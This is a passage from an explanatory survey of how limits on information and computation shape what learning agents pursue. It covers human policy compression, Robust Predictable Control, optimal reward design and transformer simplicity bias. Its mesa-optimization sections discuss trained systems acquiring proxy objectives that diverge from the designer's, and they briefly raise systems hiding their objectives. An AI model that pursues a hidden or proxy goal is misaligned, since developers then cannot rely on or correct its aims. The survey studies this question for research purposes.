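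People with simpler policies also perseverated more. In the task with a key that was correct for every image, the correlation between a person's policy complexity and their preference for the shared key was −0.82. Part of this correlation is expected because both measures come from the same choices, but a person who pressed keys at random would have had a simple policy without favouring any key. Lai and Gershman also reanalysed data from 40 people who had learned varying numbers of images, and found that the bias grew slightly, though not steadily, with the number of images. Most participants earned less than the best possible reward for their policy complexity, so the theory leaves some of their errors unexplained. Motor habits or similar effects may account for part of the repetition.

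The bias also depends on the value of time. In *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 198 people chose among four keys for four images, two of which shared a best key. The pause between trials was 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds. When the pause is longer, the extra time for a slower answer is a smaller share of the total, so it makes sense to use more information. With longer pauses, people did respond more slowly and with more complex policies, and the shared key influenced their choices less on images where it was wrong.

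### How the cost of information grows

The two-state example applies the same penalty to every bit. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, asked whether people's mental effort works that way. They give the example of a doctor who could tailor every prescription to the patient but, to save effort, often prescribes something that works reasonably well for most people. In four experiments with similar image-and-key tasks, they varied the pause between trials (97 people in the analysis), the number of images (99 and 153 people) and the size of the reward (119 people). People's policy complexity rose with longer pauses, more images and larger rewards, whereas it would have stayed the same if they had a fixed capacity and always used all of it. It was also consistently lower than the level that would have earned the most money for the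 time spent, which suggests that people were also taking mental effort into account.

Liu and colleagues compared three forms of that cost: none, one proportional to policy complexity, and a quadratic one,

$$\text{cost}=\theta_1 I+\theta_2 I^2$$

The quadratic form predicted people's complexity best in all four experiments, though most of the improvement came from including any cost. In the first experiment, the predictive accuracy score rose from −404 with no cost to 134 with a proportional cost and 162 with a quadratic cost. The gap between the proportional and quadratic forms was widest in the reward experiment, where they scored −276 and −149, respectively.

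Under a quadratic cost, each extra bit costs more than the last. If we estimate a person's cost per bit from an easy task and assume it is constant, we will overestimate how much information they would use in a harder one. The shape of the cost also affects when defaults appear. In the two-state example, the agent ignores the state only if the cost starts at 0.5 per bit or higher. If mental costs start low and rise steeply, people should almost always use a little information and rarely use all of it. They would then often be in the range where their actions are hardest to predict.

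The evidence for the shape of the cost is weaker than the evidence that a cost exists. The researchers registered their predictions about behaviour in advance but fitted the cost models afterwards. In the low-reward condition of the reward experiment, correct answers could earn participants less than one cent in total, so people who cared only about money should have ignored the images. They did not, and the model fitted only after the researchers assumed that a correct answer there felt worth 75 per cent as much as in the high-reward condition. That may well be true, since people like to be right, but it saves the cost-based explanation by changing the assumed goal.

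### Robust Predictable Control

A robot's sensors can produce far more distinct situations than anyone could list in a table, so engineers train a neural network with the information limit built in. *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) did this fairly directly, by penalizing policies that needed a lot of information without earning much more reward. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, added two things that the two-state example leaves out. An agent that acts repeatedly can predict part of what it is about to observe, and its own actions affect what it will observe next. Their method, known as RPC, solves

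$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[I(s_{1:\infty};z_{1:\infty})\big]\le C$$

The observation at step t is s_t, and the policy chooses an action using only z_t, a summary of s_t. The factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count less. The budget C applies to the whole sequence of observations, not to each one separately.

RPC trains three networks together. An encoder φ turns each observation into a summary, a model m predicts the next summary from the current one and the action, and the policy picks the action. The agent's reward at each step becomes

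$$\tilde r_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)-\log \phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big]$$

where λ is the price of information. The φ term charges the agent for the detail it takes from the new observation, and the m term refunds whatever the model had already predicted. If the prediction was as precise as the encoder's own summary, the two cancel and the observation costs nothing, so the agent pays only for surprises. During training, the algorithm adjusts λ until the agent's average use of information fits the budget.

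The agent can also use less information by going where there are few surprises. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in two driving simulations that rewarded speed and penalized collisions. With a tight limit on information, the agent overtook fewer cars, and when it had to stay in its lane, it left a longer gap to the car in front. The agent needed more bits per observation when it was within 15 metres of another car, and it avoided this by staying more than 30 metres back.

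Eysenbach and colleagues report that RPC earned up to five times the return of a standard information bottleneck, which penalizes the information in each observation as if the agent could predict none of it. In one task, which used a simulated two-legged walker, every method was limited to 0.3 bits per observation. RPC earned 3,562 points, compared with 1,978 for a bottleneck with a memory network. It earned nearly seven times as much as two versions without a memory network, which each earned about 530. With few bits, the agent often earned less on its training task than it would have without a limit, a drawback that the researchers consider probably unavoidable.

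Their robustness tests changed the conditions after training:

- **Missing observations.** The researchers deleted a random share of the observations, and RPC filled the gaps with its own predictions. It did about as well as the alternatives when nothing was missing and better when much was.
- **Hostile disturbances.** An adversary made small changes, chosen to do the most harm, to the movements or observations of a simulated four-legged robot. Disturbances to its movements flipped the robot over when it used 3 bits or more, but robots with smaller budgets stayed upright.
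- **Altered physics.** Compressed policies coped better than an uncompressed one when the robot became heavier or the ground more slippery.

Theory also guarantees that an agent that stops looking and acts only on its own predictions loses at most R_max√(C/2), where R_max is the highest return any run can achieve. For a budget of C = 0.02, the loss is at most a tenth of R_max. But once C reaches 2, the bound equals R_max, and an agent that uses 0.3 bits at every step passes that point after about ten steps. The guarantee is therefore too weak to be useful for policies like the ones in the experiments, and the case for robustness depends on the tests.

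### What later work found

Later experiments mostly confirm that compression makes behaviour more regular. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, compressed the agent's sequence of actions instead of its observations. One version earned extra reward when a second network could predict its next action from its recent ones. When controlling simulated robots, this agent held some joints still and switched others between two extremes. It earned the most reward per bit in five of eight tasks. In several of them, however, its total reward was only about three quarters that of a version that judged simplicity with an ordinary file-compression program. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) used RPC for comparison, with budgets of 2 and 5 bits, and found that simpler policies also made the agent's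 path through its environment less random, although RPC does not aim for that directly.

The evidence on robustness is more mixed. *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks* (2023) tested a standard information bottleneck, not RPC. The bottleneck sometimes made performance worse in navigation and fusion reactor control, where the test conditions differed from training in more complicated ways. An agent under a tight limit keeps the information that was most useful in training, but it may need other information in new conditions.

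Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in two small grid worlds whose layouts changed, one with holes in a frozen lake and the other with a cliff. They gave agents 100 attempts at each of 20 successive layouts and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds. Agents under a heavier information penalty lost less when the layout changed, but also earned less by the end of each layout. Under the heaviest penalties, agents sometimes did better straight after a change than before it, though Wu and Sims warn that this may only mean the agents were still learning. Behaviour still varied under the penalty, because policies continued to depend on the agent's position near the holes and the cliff edge, where mistakes were serious.

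Compression did not reliably make training runs more alike. Wu and Sims report that simpler policies varied more from seed to seed, but that in the cliff world the spread of returns was larger for complex policies. These are differences in reward, so they do not show whether the runs led to different goals.

RPC's summaries are also a poor guide to the agent's goal. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) notes that RPC trains the summaries to predict one another while the agent maximizes reward, without explicitly requiring them to predict the reward. An observer who saw only the driving agent's behaviour could easily misread its goal too. Its long following distance looks like a concern for safety, and the reward did penalize collisions, but the extra distance also reduced the information it needed. If staying close to another car needed less information than keeping its distance,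 the agent would presumably follow more closely.

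## When planning is limited: why a different goal can serve the designer better

In the driving simulations, the reward stayed the same and the limit on information changed how the agent pursued it. A designer can also change the reward to suit the limit. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program. Most programs can't plan as far ahead as the end of the game, when the reward for winning comes, so the designer might also reward taking the opponent's queen. The designer still cares only about winning, but a program with this extra goal may win more often.

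### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of reward as a problem in its own right. Let h be the history of everything an agent observes and does over N steps, and h_t the part of it up to step t. The designer's reward R_O measures how well the agent serves the designer. The agent's own reward R is the one it tries to maximize. Their averages over the history are

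$$U_O(h)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}R_O(h_t),\qquad U_R(h)=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}R(h_t)$$

The agent G makes U_R as high as its limits allow. The designer wants U_O to be high, and so looks for

$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E\big[U_O(h)\mid h\sim\langle G(R),M\rangle\big]$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, and the average is over the histories produced when the agent acts in environment M with reward R. This is the *optimal reward problem*, which most designers skip by giving the agent R_O.

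As long as R_O is among the candidates, the best reward can never do worse than R_O. It also cannot do better if the agent has no limits, because an unlimited agent with R_O already gets the highest possible score. Writing V for the expected value of U_O,

$$V(\text{limited},R_O)\ \le\ V(\text{limited},R^*)\ \le\ V(\text{unlimited},R_O)$$

So a different goal can help the designer only if the agent is limited.

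### Foraging with a short horizon

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) measured how much a different goal helps. The agent is a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid. Walls turn each row into a corridor with a dead end on the right, so the bird can change rows only on the left. A worm lies at the dead end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the dead end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

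In the first experiment the bird can see the worm from anywhere, but it plans only d steps ahead. It rates action a in situation s by

$$Q_d(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{d-1}(s',a')\Big],\qquad Q_0=0$$

where T̂ is the bird's learned estimate of where each action leads and γ is 0.99. With the designer's reward, a bird too far from the worm rates every action at zero and picks one at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore considered rewards of the form

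$$R(s,a,h)=\beta_E\,\phi_E(s)+\beta_c\Big(1-\frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\Big)$$

The first feature, φ_E, is 1 just after the bird has eaten. The second depends on c, the number of steps since the bird last took action a in situation s. It is 0 for an action the bird took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. When no worm is in range, a bird with this reward tours the corridors instead of dithering.

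A computer searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the reward made no difference, because a bird that does not plan acts at random whatever its reward. It also made no difference at depth 8 or above. The furthest worm is six moves away, and eating it and registering the reward take one step each, so at depth 8 the bird can always plan as far as the reward. Between these depths, the added reward helped a lot. In some cases a bird with the best reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

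### Different limits, different goals

In the second experiment the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could see the worm only when standing on the same square. It also treated what it saw at each moment as a full description of the world, so it could not remember which corridors it had just found empty. The third and fourth experiments gave the bird a model of the world that was wrong in one place. In one, a dark room covered two squares that the bird could not tell apart. In the other, a fan that the model could not represent blew the bird back from the direct route to the worm. In both of these experiments, the candidate rewards included a term for places where the bird's predictions had recently failed and another for actions it had seldom tried. The table gives worms eaten per step.

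| Limit | Random actions | Designer's reward | Best internal reward | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see distant worms | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The benchmark for the first limit is an agent that remembers where it has looked. For the other two, it is the best agent that goes around the trouble spot.

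With the designer's reward for eating worms, the short-sighted bird ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. Its model predicted food wherever it had found food before, so it kept returning to the same spot. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.989 on actions not taken recently and 0.147 on eating. With this reward, the bird ate about 65 per cent as much as the agent with a memory, although its model was no better than before.

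With faulty maps, a different goal worked better. In both worlds the best reward strongly penalized places where the bird's predictions failed, with weights of −0.963 and −0.975, and slightly favoured actions the bird had seldom tried. These rewards led the bird to avoid the dark room and the fan. Each world's best reward also worked well in the other.

These results give some hope of predicting a goal from a limit. In the dark room, Sorg and colleagues expected the signs of the weights, but not their sizes. But they had chosen the candidate rewards with each limit in mind, so the search could only find goals they had already thought of.

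The fifth experiment is partly an exception. The agent had to swing up a jointed arm, but it could distinguish the arm's positions only at a limited resolution. A reward for height helped at every resolution but the coarsest, and the best reward found was about the same throughout, at −0.1 plus the height of the tip. So making a limit more or less severe does not always change the best goal.

### A goal that reverses

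In other cases, a small change in how severe the limit is reverses the best goal. Sorg put a trial-and-error learner on a larger grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer, and eating a fish is worth 1. But to catch a fish, the agent must first pick up a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length.

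| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 12,000 | Slightly positive | None |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative |
| 26,000 and over | Strongly negative | Strongly positive |

In the middle range of lifetimes, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it. The designer does best with an agent that dislikes fish, even though the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. An extra 1,000 steps of life reverses both preferences. To predict this reversal, a forecaster would need to know how long this particular agent takes to learn to fish. The reversal came later for agents that took more random actions, because they found it harder to carry a worm without eating it.

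The distance between the designer's goal and the best internal goal therefore need not change steadily as a limit tightens. As the lifetime shortens, the best agent goes from seeking fish to avoiding them, and then to not caring about them. In the foraging grid, the benefit of a different goal is zero when the limit is loosest or tightest, and largest somewhere in between. We therefore can't tell how much a system's goal is likely to differ from the designer's just by measuring its computation.

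These comparisons all leave out the computing time needed to find the better reward. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) counted the search as part of the agent's own computing time. In a slightly larger foraging grid, the search was worthwhile only when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the agent did better by keeping the designer's reward and planning further ahead. In the board game Othello, searching for a reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest settings, but agents that searched still beat those that spent the same time on planning alone.

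### Why natural selection might favour a want for food

Singh and colleagues originally posed the problem about animals. Reproductive success corresponds to the designer's reward, natural selection to the search, and what the animal finds rewarding from birth to the agent's reward. In one of their simulations, an animal lives on a grid with two boxes, and food is available only at the moment a closed box opens. The boxes are empty for the first half of the animal's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 candidate rewards gave a hungry animal −0.05 most of the time but −0.01 while a box was opening. Opening a box was therefore mildly rewarding in itself, although it didn't help the animal succeed until food appeared. By then the animal had learned where the boxes were by playing with them.

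Economists have made a similar argument about people. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, addresses why people care about food for its own sake instead of only about having offspring. The proposed explanation is that a long evolutionary history has established that food is good for survival, while only the individual knows where the food is. If natural selection builds in the desire for food and the individual uses local knowledge to find it, the result can be the best available choice.

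Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue, as quoted by Singh and colleagues, that a person who fully understood how the world works would do strictly better by caring only about the number of descendants. Wants for food and sex have evolutionary value because nobody has that understanding. Sorg illustrates their view with the fear of snakes. Many people still fear a particular snake after being told it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and learning by experience is dangerous. Built-in wants may also mislead people about their own satisfaction. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that natural selection may have favoured a tendency to overestimate how much one will enjoy what one chooses.

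The argument about food also applies to status if high status reliably brought food, allies or mates over many generations. People would struggle to calculate how a neighbour's respect affects their number of grandchildren, so wanting respect for its own sake could work better than calculating. We can't tell from the argument about food whether status did bring those benefits, because that is a question about human history. The same reasoning could also explain almost any want after the fact.

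The economists' argument is also mainly about missing information rather than limited computation. Early humans could not have inferred the existence of genes from what they saw, however long they thought. More computation would have helped the bird that planned too few steps ahead, but it would not have removed the advantage of wanting food.

### Proxies as computation done in advance

Hubinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to machine learning. They consider a trained system that searches among possible plans for one that serves its goal. If that goal is the designer's objective, the system has to work out in each situation which outcomes serve it. This takes computation, and mistakes lower the system's score. Training can do that work in advance by giving the system a goal that is already a good proxy for the objective, so the system can use its computation to find better plans. Hubinger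 and colleagues call this pre-computation, and their example is the child with the stubbed toe.

To estimate roughly when this would matter, suppose the cleaning robot needs 6 units of computation per decision to judge the floors, but none to read its dust bag. Each unit it uses for planning halves the share of possible cleaning that it misses. Suppose also that, with the same amount of planning, a robot that aims for a full bag does 95 per cent as much cleaning as one that aims for clean floors.

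| Units per decision | Cleaning done, aiming for clean floors | Cleaning done, aiming for a full bag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 71% |
| 6 | 0% | 94% |
| 8 | 75% | 95% |
| 12 | 98% | 95% |

The proxy's advantage peaks at 6 units and disappears a little above 10. The advantage also depends on how reliably a full bag goes with clean floors. If that reliability were 70 per cent instead of 95, the robot that aims for clean floors would already be ahead at 8 units. Hubinger and colleagues likewise require a fairly stable relationship between proxy and objective. They expect more pressure towards proxies in complex environments, where a proxy can save more work.

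A proxy may also take less space to represent than the designer's objective. Many more goals match the objective only in training than match it everywhere, so some proxies will probably be simpler. The saving is greatest when the system's inputs contain little information about the objective, as with early humans, who had little information about their genes. A system that can read a description of what its designer wants saves less by using a proxy.

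A penalty on running time can therefore both help and hurt the designer. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to make training less likely to produce systems that search for plans, since stored heuristics are faster. But if such a system does emerge, the penalty favours one with a proxy objective that takes little compute to pursue, even where the designer's objective would have scored better without the penalty. Whether the penalty would also rule out objectives that a system hides is a separate question.

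### From choosing a goal to training one

The experiments with birds and worms look like direct support for this argument, and the mathematics is similar. Hubinger and colleagues describe training as a search for parameters θ such that

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb E\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb E\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

O_base is the objective that training scores, O_mesa is the system's own objective, and π_θ is the policy it arrives at. As in the optimal reward problem, one search selects for behaviour that scores well on the first objective, and another search, guided by the second objective, produces that behaviour. But the formula assumes that the system finds the best possible policy for its own objective. A system with the training objective would then get the highest possible score, and one with a proxy objective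 could at most match it, as pressing the button matches lighting the lamp. The argument from limited computation therefore applies only to a system that plans imperfectly, like the bird.

A bigger difference is how the goal comes about. Sorg and colleagues wrote the bird's planner themselves and tried out different rewards in the one place they had left for them. Ordinary training has no separate place for a reward and adjusts all the parameters to get better-scoring behaviour. It could overcome a short planning horizon by changing the goal, improving the planner or replacing planning with heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues expect mostly heuristics when developers spend much more computation on training a system than on running it. Such a system would still have a behavioural objective, but that objective need not make planning easier.

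The closest thing to a bridge is a method that Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed for improving an agent's reward while it acts. They treat the reward as a set of parameters θ that the planner turns into behaviour. If μ(a|o) is the probability that the agent takes action a after observation o, then in outline

$$\nabla_\theta U_O=\sum_{o,a}\frac{\partial U_O}{\partial \mu(a\mid o)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu(a\mid o)$$

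The first factor is how a change in behaviour affects the designer's score, which standard training methods already estimate. The second is how a change in the agent's reward affects its behaviour, which takes about as much computation as planning. The method follows this gradient uphill, changing the agent's reward in the direction that raises the designer's score.

In the main test, foraging birds began with the designer's reward. Those that planned too few steps ahead learned a different reward and ate more worms than birds whose reward stayed fixed. Birds that could plan all the way to the worm gained nothing from learning a reward. In another test, the birds' map left out the walls. Learning took more than ten times as long, but at every planning depth tested the birds eventually foraged as well as possible, because the learned reward made up for the faulty map. Gradient training on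 the designer's score can therefore produce a goal that differs from the designer's and compensates for a limit, without anyone having to pick that goal from a list.

However, the researchers fixed the planner and its depth, so these birds could learn only a reward through the gradient, not better planning. At depth 0 there is no planning, and the method reduces to a standard way of training policies. The "reward" is then just a score for each action, and it makes little sense to call it a goal.

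Sorg and colleagues also proved a result that makes the two cases hard to tell apart. Take any table C(o,a) of scores for actions, and define a reward by

$$R(o,a)=C(o,a)-\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\max_{a'}C(o',a')$$

where T is the agent's model of what follows each action. An agent that plans without limit using R behaves exactly like one that does not plan and simply follows the scores in C. Nobody watching them in training could say which one had a goal. If the walls moved and the planner learned the new layout, it could change its route, while the other agent would carry on as before.

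A more direct test would let training shape both the goal and the planner, and vary only the computation available for each decision. Researchers would repeat the training with many seeds, then test the trained systems where the proxy and the intended objective lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did part of this when they trained agents to open chests and found that the agents had learned to collect keys, but they did not vary how much the agents could compute. If limited computation favours proxies, more runs should produce systems that pursue a proxy as the computation budget shrinks, until the systems can no longer pursue any goal competently.

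## How training trades fit against complexity

Unlike Sorg's birds, which could learn only a new reward, a network in ordinary training can reach many solutions, and several may score about equally well. The solution it reaches depends partly on how well each one fits the training data and partly on how complicated each is. For some small tasks, researchers have turned this trade-off into a formula that predicts a network's outputs at most stages of training without using its parameters.

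### Simplicity bias and how to measure it

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of a learning process to prefer solutions that are simpler by some measure. One likely cause is that far more parameter settings produce a given simple function than a given complicated one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that a function's share of the possible settings falls roughly exponentially as its complexity grows. If the share halves with every extra bit in the function's description, a network with random parameters is about a thousand times as likely to compute a particular 20-bit function as a particular 30-bit one. Training starts from random parameters, so it has a much better chance of finding the simple function.

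Researchers measure simplicity in several ways. One is *description length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. No algorithm can compute this number in general, but researchers can estimate it, for example by compressing a program's code with file-compression software. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) estimate it from how easily networks learn the function. They train networks on larger and larger sets of examples, measure how much worse each one predicts the next batch than the final network does, and add up the differences. A function that a network can learn from a few examples counts as simple.

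*Parameter norm* is the overall size of the parameters, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. Developers often penalize it during training, a practice known as weight decay. If θ stands for the parameters and c for the strength of the penalty, training minimizes

$$\text{error on the training data}+\frac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The *effective number of parameters* is roughly how many parameters a solution depends on. If a two-parameter network has error w₁² + w₂², the settings with error below ε form a disc of area πε. If the error is just w₁², then w₂ can take any value in its range, and the area is proportional to √ε. The exponent of ε is the solution's *local learning coefficient*. In this example it is 1 when both parameters matter and ½ when only one does, so doubling it gives the number of parameters that matter. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals,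 Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated this coefficient for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher coefficient were harder to compress without losing accuracy. When models were compressed by storing each parameter less precisely, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

These measures often agree, but not always. In many networks, multiplying one parameter by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. If both parameters start at 1, this raises their norm from about 1.4 to about 10, but the function and its description length stay the same. A function with a short program can also be awkward for a network to compute. Adding two numbers and taking a remainder takes one line of code, but small networks do it with sines and cosines at several frequencies.

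*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) points out that the theory connecting small norms to simple functions mostly covers restricted cases, and that description length is hard to measure in neural networks. It proposes measuring simplicity by the degree of a polynomial that approximates the network instead. The choice of measure matters for forecasting because the claim that training favours the simpler goal can't be used to predict which goal a system will learn without a way to compare the goals' simplicity.

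### More data can change which solution is best

Marty and colleagues combine fit and complexity by asking which solution gives the shortest description of the training answers. For N examples, the expected length is, apart from a constant,

$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe solution p. D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the solution's predictions are imperfect. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while a complicated rule takes 600 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits per example. The complicated rule takes 500 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it becomes the better choice after 1,250 examples.

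The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was below or above 5, and the researchers could make the digit's colour or a small watermark predict the answer too. When colour competed with shape, networks relied on colour if they had few examples and on shape if they had many. When shape competed with watermarks that predicted the answer better but came in many patterns, networks relied on shape first and on watermarks once they had enough data. More data therefore moved networks towards shape, the intended feature, in the first case and away from it in the second.

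The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden jump between features, but the networks switched gradually, probably because a real network can rely partly on each feature. To estimate each feature's complexity, the researchers had to train separate networks on data in which only that feature was informative, which they could do because they had designed the features.

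### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, examined how the preferred solution changes during a single training run. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on mixtures of 4 to 4,096 tasks. In the simplest setting, each task is an urn with its own proportions of coloured balls. The transformer receives a sequence of balls from one urn and must predict the next ball.

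There are two sensible strategies. The *memorizing predictor* assumes the urn is one of the D training urns. It averages their proportions, weighting each urn by how likely it is to have produced the balls so far. The *generalizing predictor* allows for any proportions, so it just counts the balls of each colour and adds one to each count.

Suppose training used only two urns of red and blue balls, one 80 per cent red and the other 20 per cent red. After 12 red and 8 blue balls, the first urn is 256 times as likely as the second, so the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.80. The generalizing predictor gives it 13/22, or 0.59. The memorizing predictor does better if the sequence came from a training urn. If it came from a new urn with 60 per cent red balls, the generalizing predictor is nearly right, and the memorizing predictor will stay near 0.80 no matter how many more balls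 are drawn.

The other two settings work similarly. In linear regression, each task is a hidden set of coefficients that turns inputs into outputs. The memorizing predictor uses only the sets from training, while the generalizing predictor estimates the coefficients from the examples in the sequence. In classification, the memorizing predictor recalls the label of a training item, and the generalizing predictor copies the label of a similar item earlier in the sequence.

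After a short initial phase, the transformers' outputs were close to those of the memorizing predictor, close to those of the generalizing predictor, or somewhere between the two. Transformers memorized when trained on few tasks and generalized when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they generalized at first and later switched to memorizing. The early generalization is surprising because the memorizing predictor almost always has a lower error on the training tasks.

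### The loss-complexity formula

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch with a rational analysis, which treats the network as an ideal learner with certain limits. Its simplicity bias gives each predictor a starting probability proportional to 2 to the power −K^β, where K is the predictor's description length in bits. Training then shifts the odds towards the predictor with the lower error, or loss. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds of memorizing (M) to generalizing (G) is

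$$\eta(N,D)=\log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

The terms are as follows:

- **ΔL(D)** is the loss gap, the generalizing predictor's average loss on training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. It shrinks as D grows, because a large collection of urns includes something close to almost any new urn.
- **N^(1−α)** is how the evidence from training adds up. A network's loss typically approaches its final level in proportion to 1/N^α, so later steps teach it less than earlier ones. Adding up 1/n^α over N steps gives a total roughly proportional to N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence.
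- **γ** sets how much that evidence counts. It depends on the network's initial loss and on training settings such as the number of sequences per step.
- **ΔK(D)^β** is the complexity gap, shorthand for log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β). To estimate each K, the researchers compressed the predictor's code and data with four programs and took the smallest result. K_M grows with D because the memorizing predictor has to store every task. The exponent β sets how heavily the network penalizes complexity.

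The formula gives the memorizing predictor a probability of σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)). The forecast for the transformer's output is then an average of the two predictors, weighted by their probabilities:

$$h=\sigma(\eta)\,M+\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G$$

Only α, β and γ are fitted to the transformers' outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them separately for each of 72 pairings of setting and network design. Each pairing included 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They held out a fifth of the combinations of N and D to check the fit. The forecasts had a mean R² of 0.97 in linear regression, where 1 is a perfect match. They agreed with the transformers' outputs 92 per cent of the time in classification and had a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn setting. Removing any of the three fitted parameters made the forecasts worse. Without β, for example, the formula's penalty for complexity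 was much too large.

These results are impressive for a formula that doesn't use the network's parameters. But the researchers estimated α, β and γ from some stages of the training runs, then predicted the other stages of those same runs. To make a forecast before training, someone would have to use values estimated from similar networks.

### When the switch happens

The two predictors are equally likely when η is zero. Solving for N gives the switching time:

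$$N_{\text{switch}}=\left(\frac{\text{complexity gap}}{\gamma\times\text{loss gap}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and the complexity gap is 20. The exponent 1/(1 − α) is then 2, so the switch comes after (20/0.1)² = 40,000 steps.

| Training steps | Log odds of memorizing | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −5.9 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | −2.7 | 6% |
| 40,000 | 0 | 50% |
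| 50,000 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 60,000 | 4.5 | 99% |

Most of the change happens between 30,000 and 50,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that, near the predicted boundary, a small difference in training time or the number of tasks had a large effect on the transformers' behaviour. A forecaster who overestimates the complexity gap by 10 per cent would still be right about the network at 10,000 steps or at 100,000. At 40,000 steps, though, the forecaster would predict a weight on memorizing of 12 per cent instead of 50.

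Doubling the complexity gap from 20 to 40 quadruples the training needed before the switch, from 40,000 to 160,000 steps. Halving the loss gap has the same effect. Adding tasks widens the complexity gap and narrows the loss gap, so the switching time should grow faster than the number of tasks. The transformers generally followed this pattern, but in the two longest experiments, which ran for up to 10 million steps, the switches did not happen at the predicted times because the shift towards memorizing slowed down. Some shorter runs also stopped partway between the two predictors, although under the formula they should eventually memorize completely. Gradually reducing the size of the training steps sometimes helped, depending on small details of the training schedule.

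Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar explanation with a different measure of complexity. They start from a result about Bayesian learning from n examples. Apart from smaller terms, it gives the log odds of memorizing as

$$n\,(\ell_G-\ell_M)-(\lambda_M-\lambda_G)\log n$$

where ℓ is each solution's loss and λ its local learning coefficient. The complexity penalty keeps growing with the amount of data, but more slowly than the evidence, so the more accurate solution eventually wins. Transformers trained on up to 128 regression tasks ended up memorizing, and those trained on 362 or more ended up generalizing.

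The formula predicts that even transformers trained on many tasks should eventually switch from generalizing to memorizing, but Carroll and colleagues never saw this happen and could not explain why. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such transformers keep moving towards the memorizing predictor relative to the generalizing one, so longer training might produce the switch. Both measures of complexity predict generalizing first and memorizing later, which makes that order more credible. They are less useful for predicting when the switch happens, because Carroll and colleagues use their formula only for qualitative predictions.

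### Wider networks memorize more

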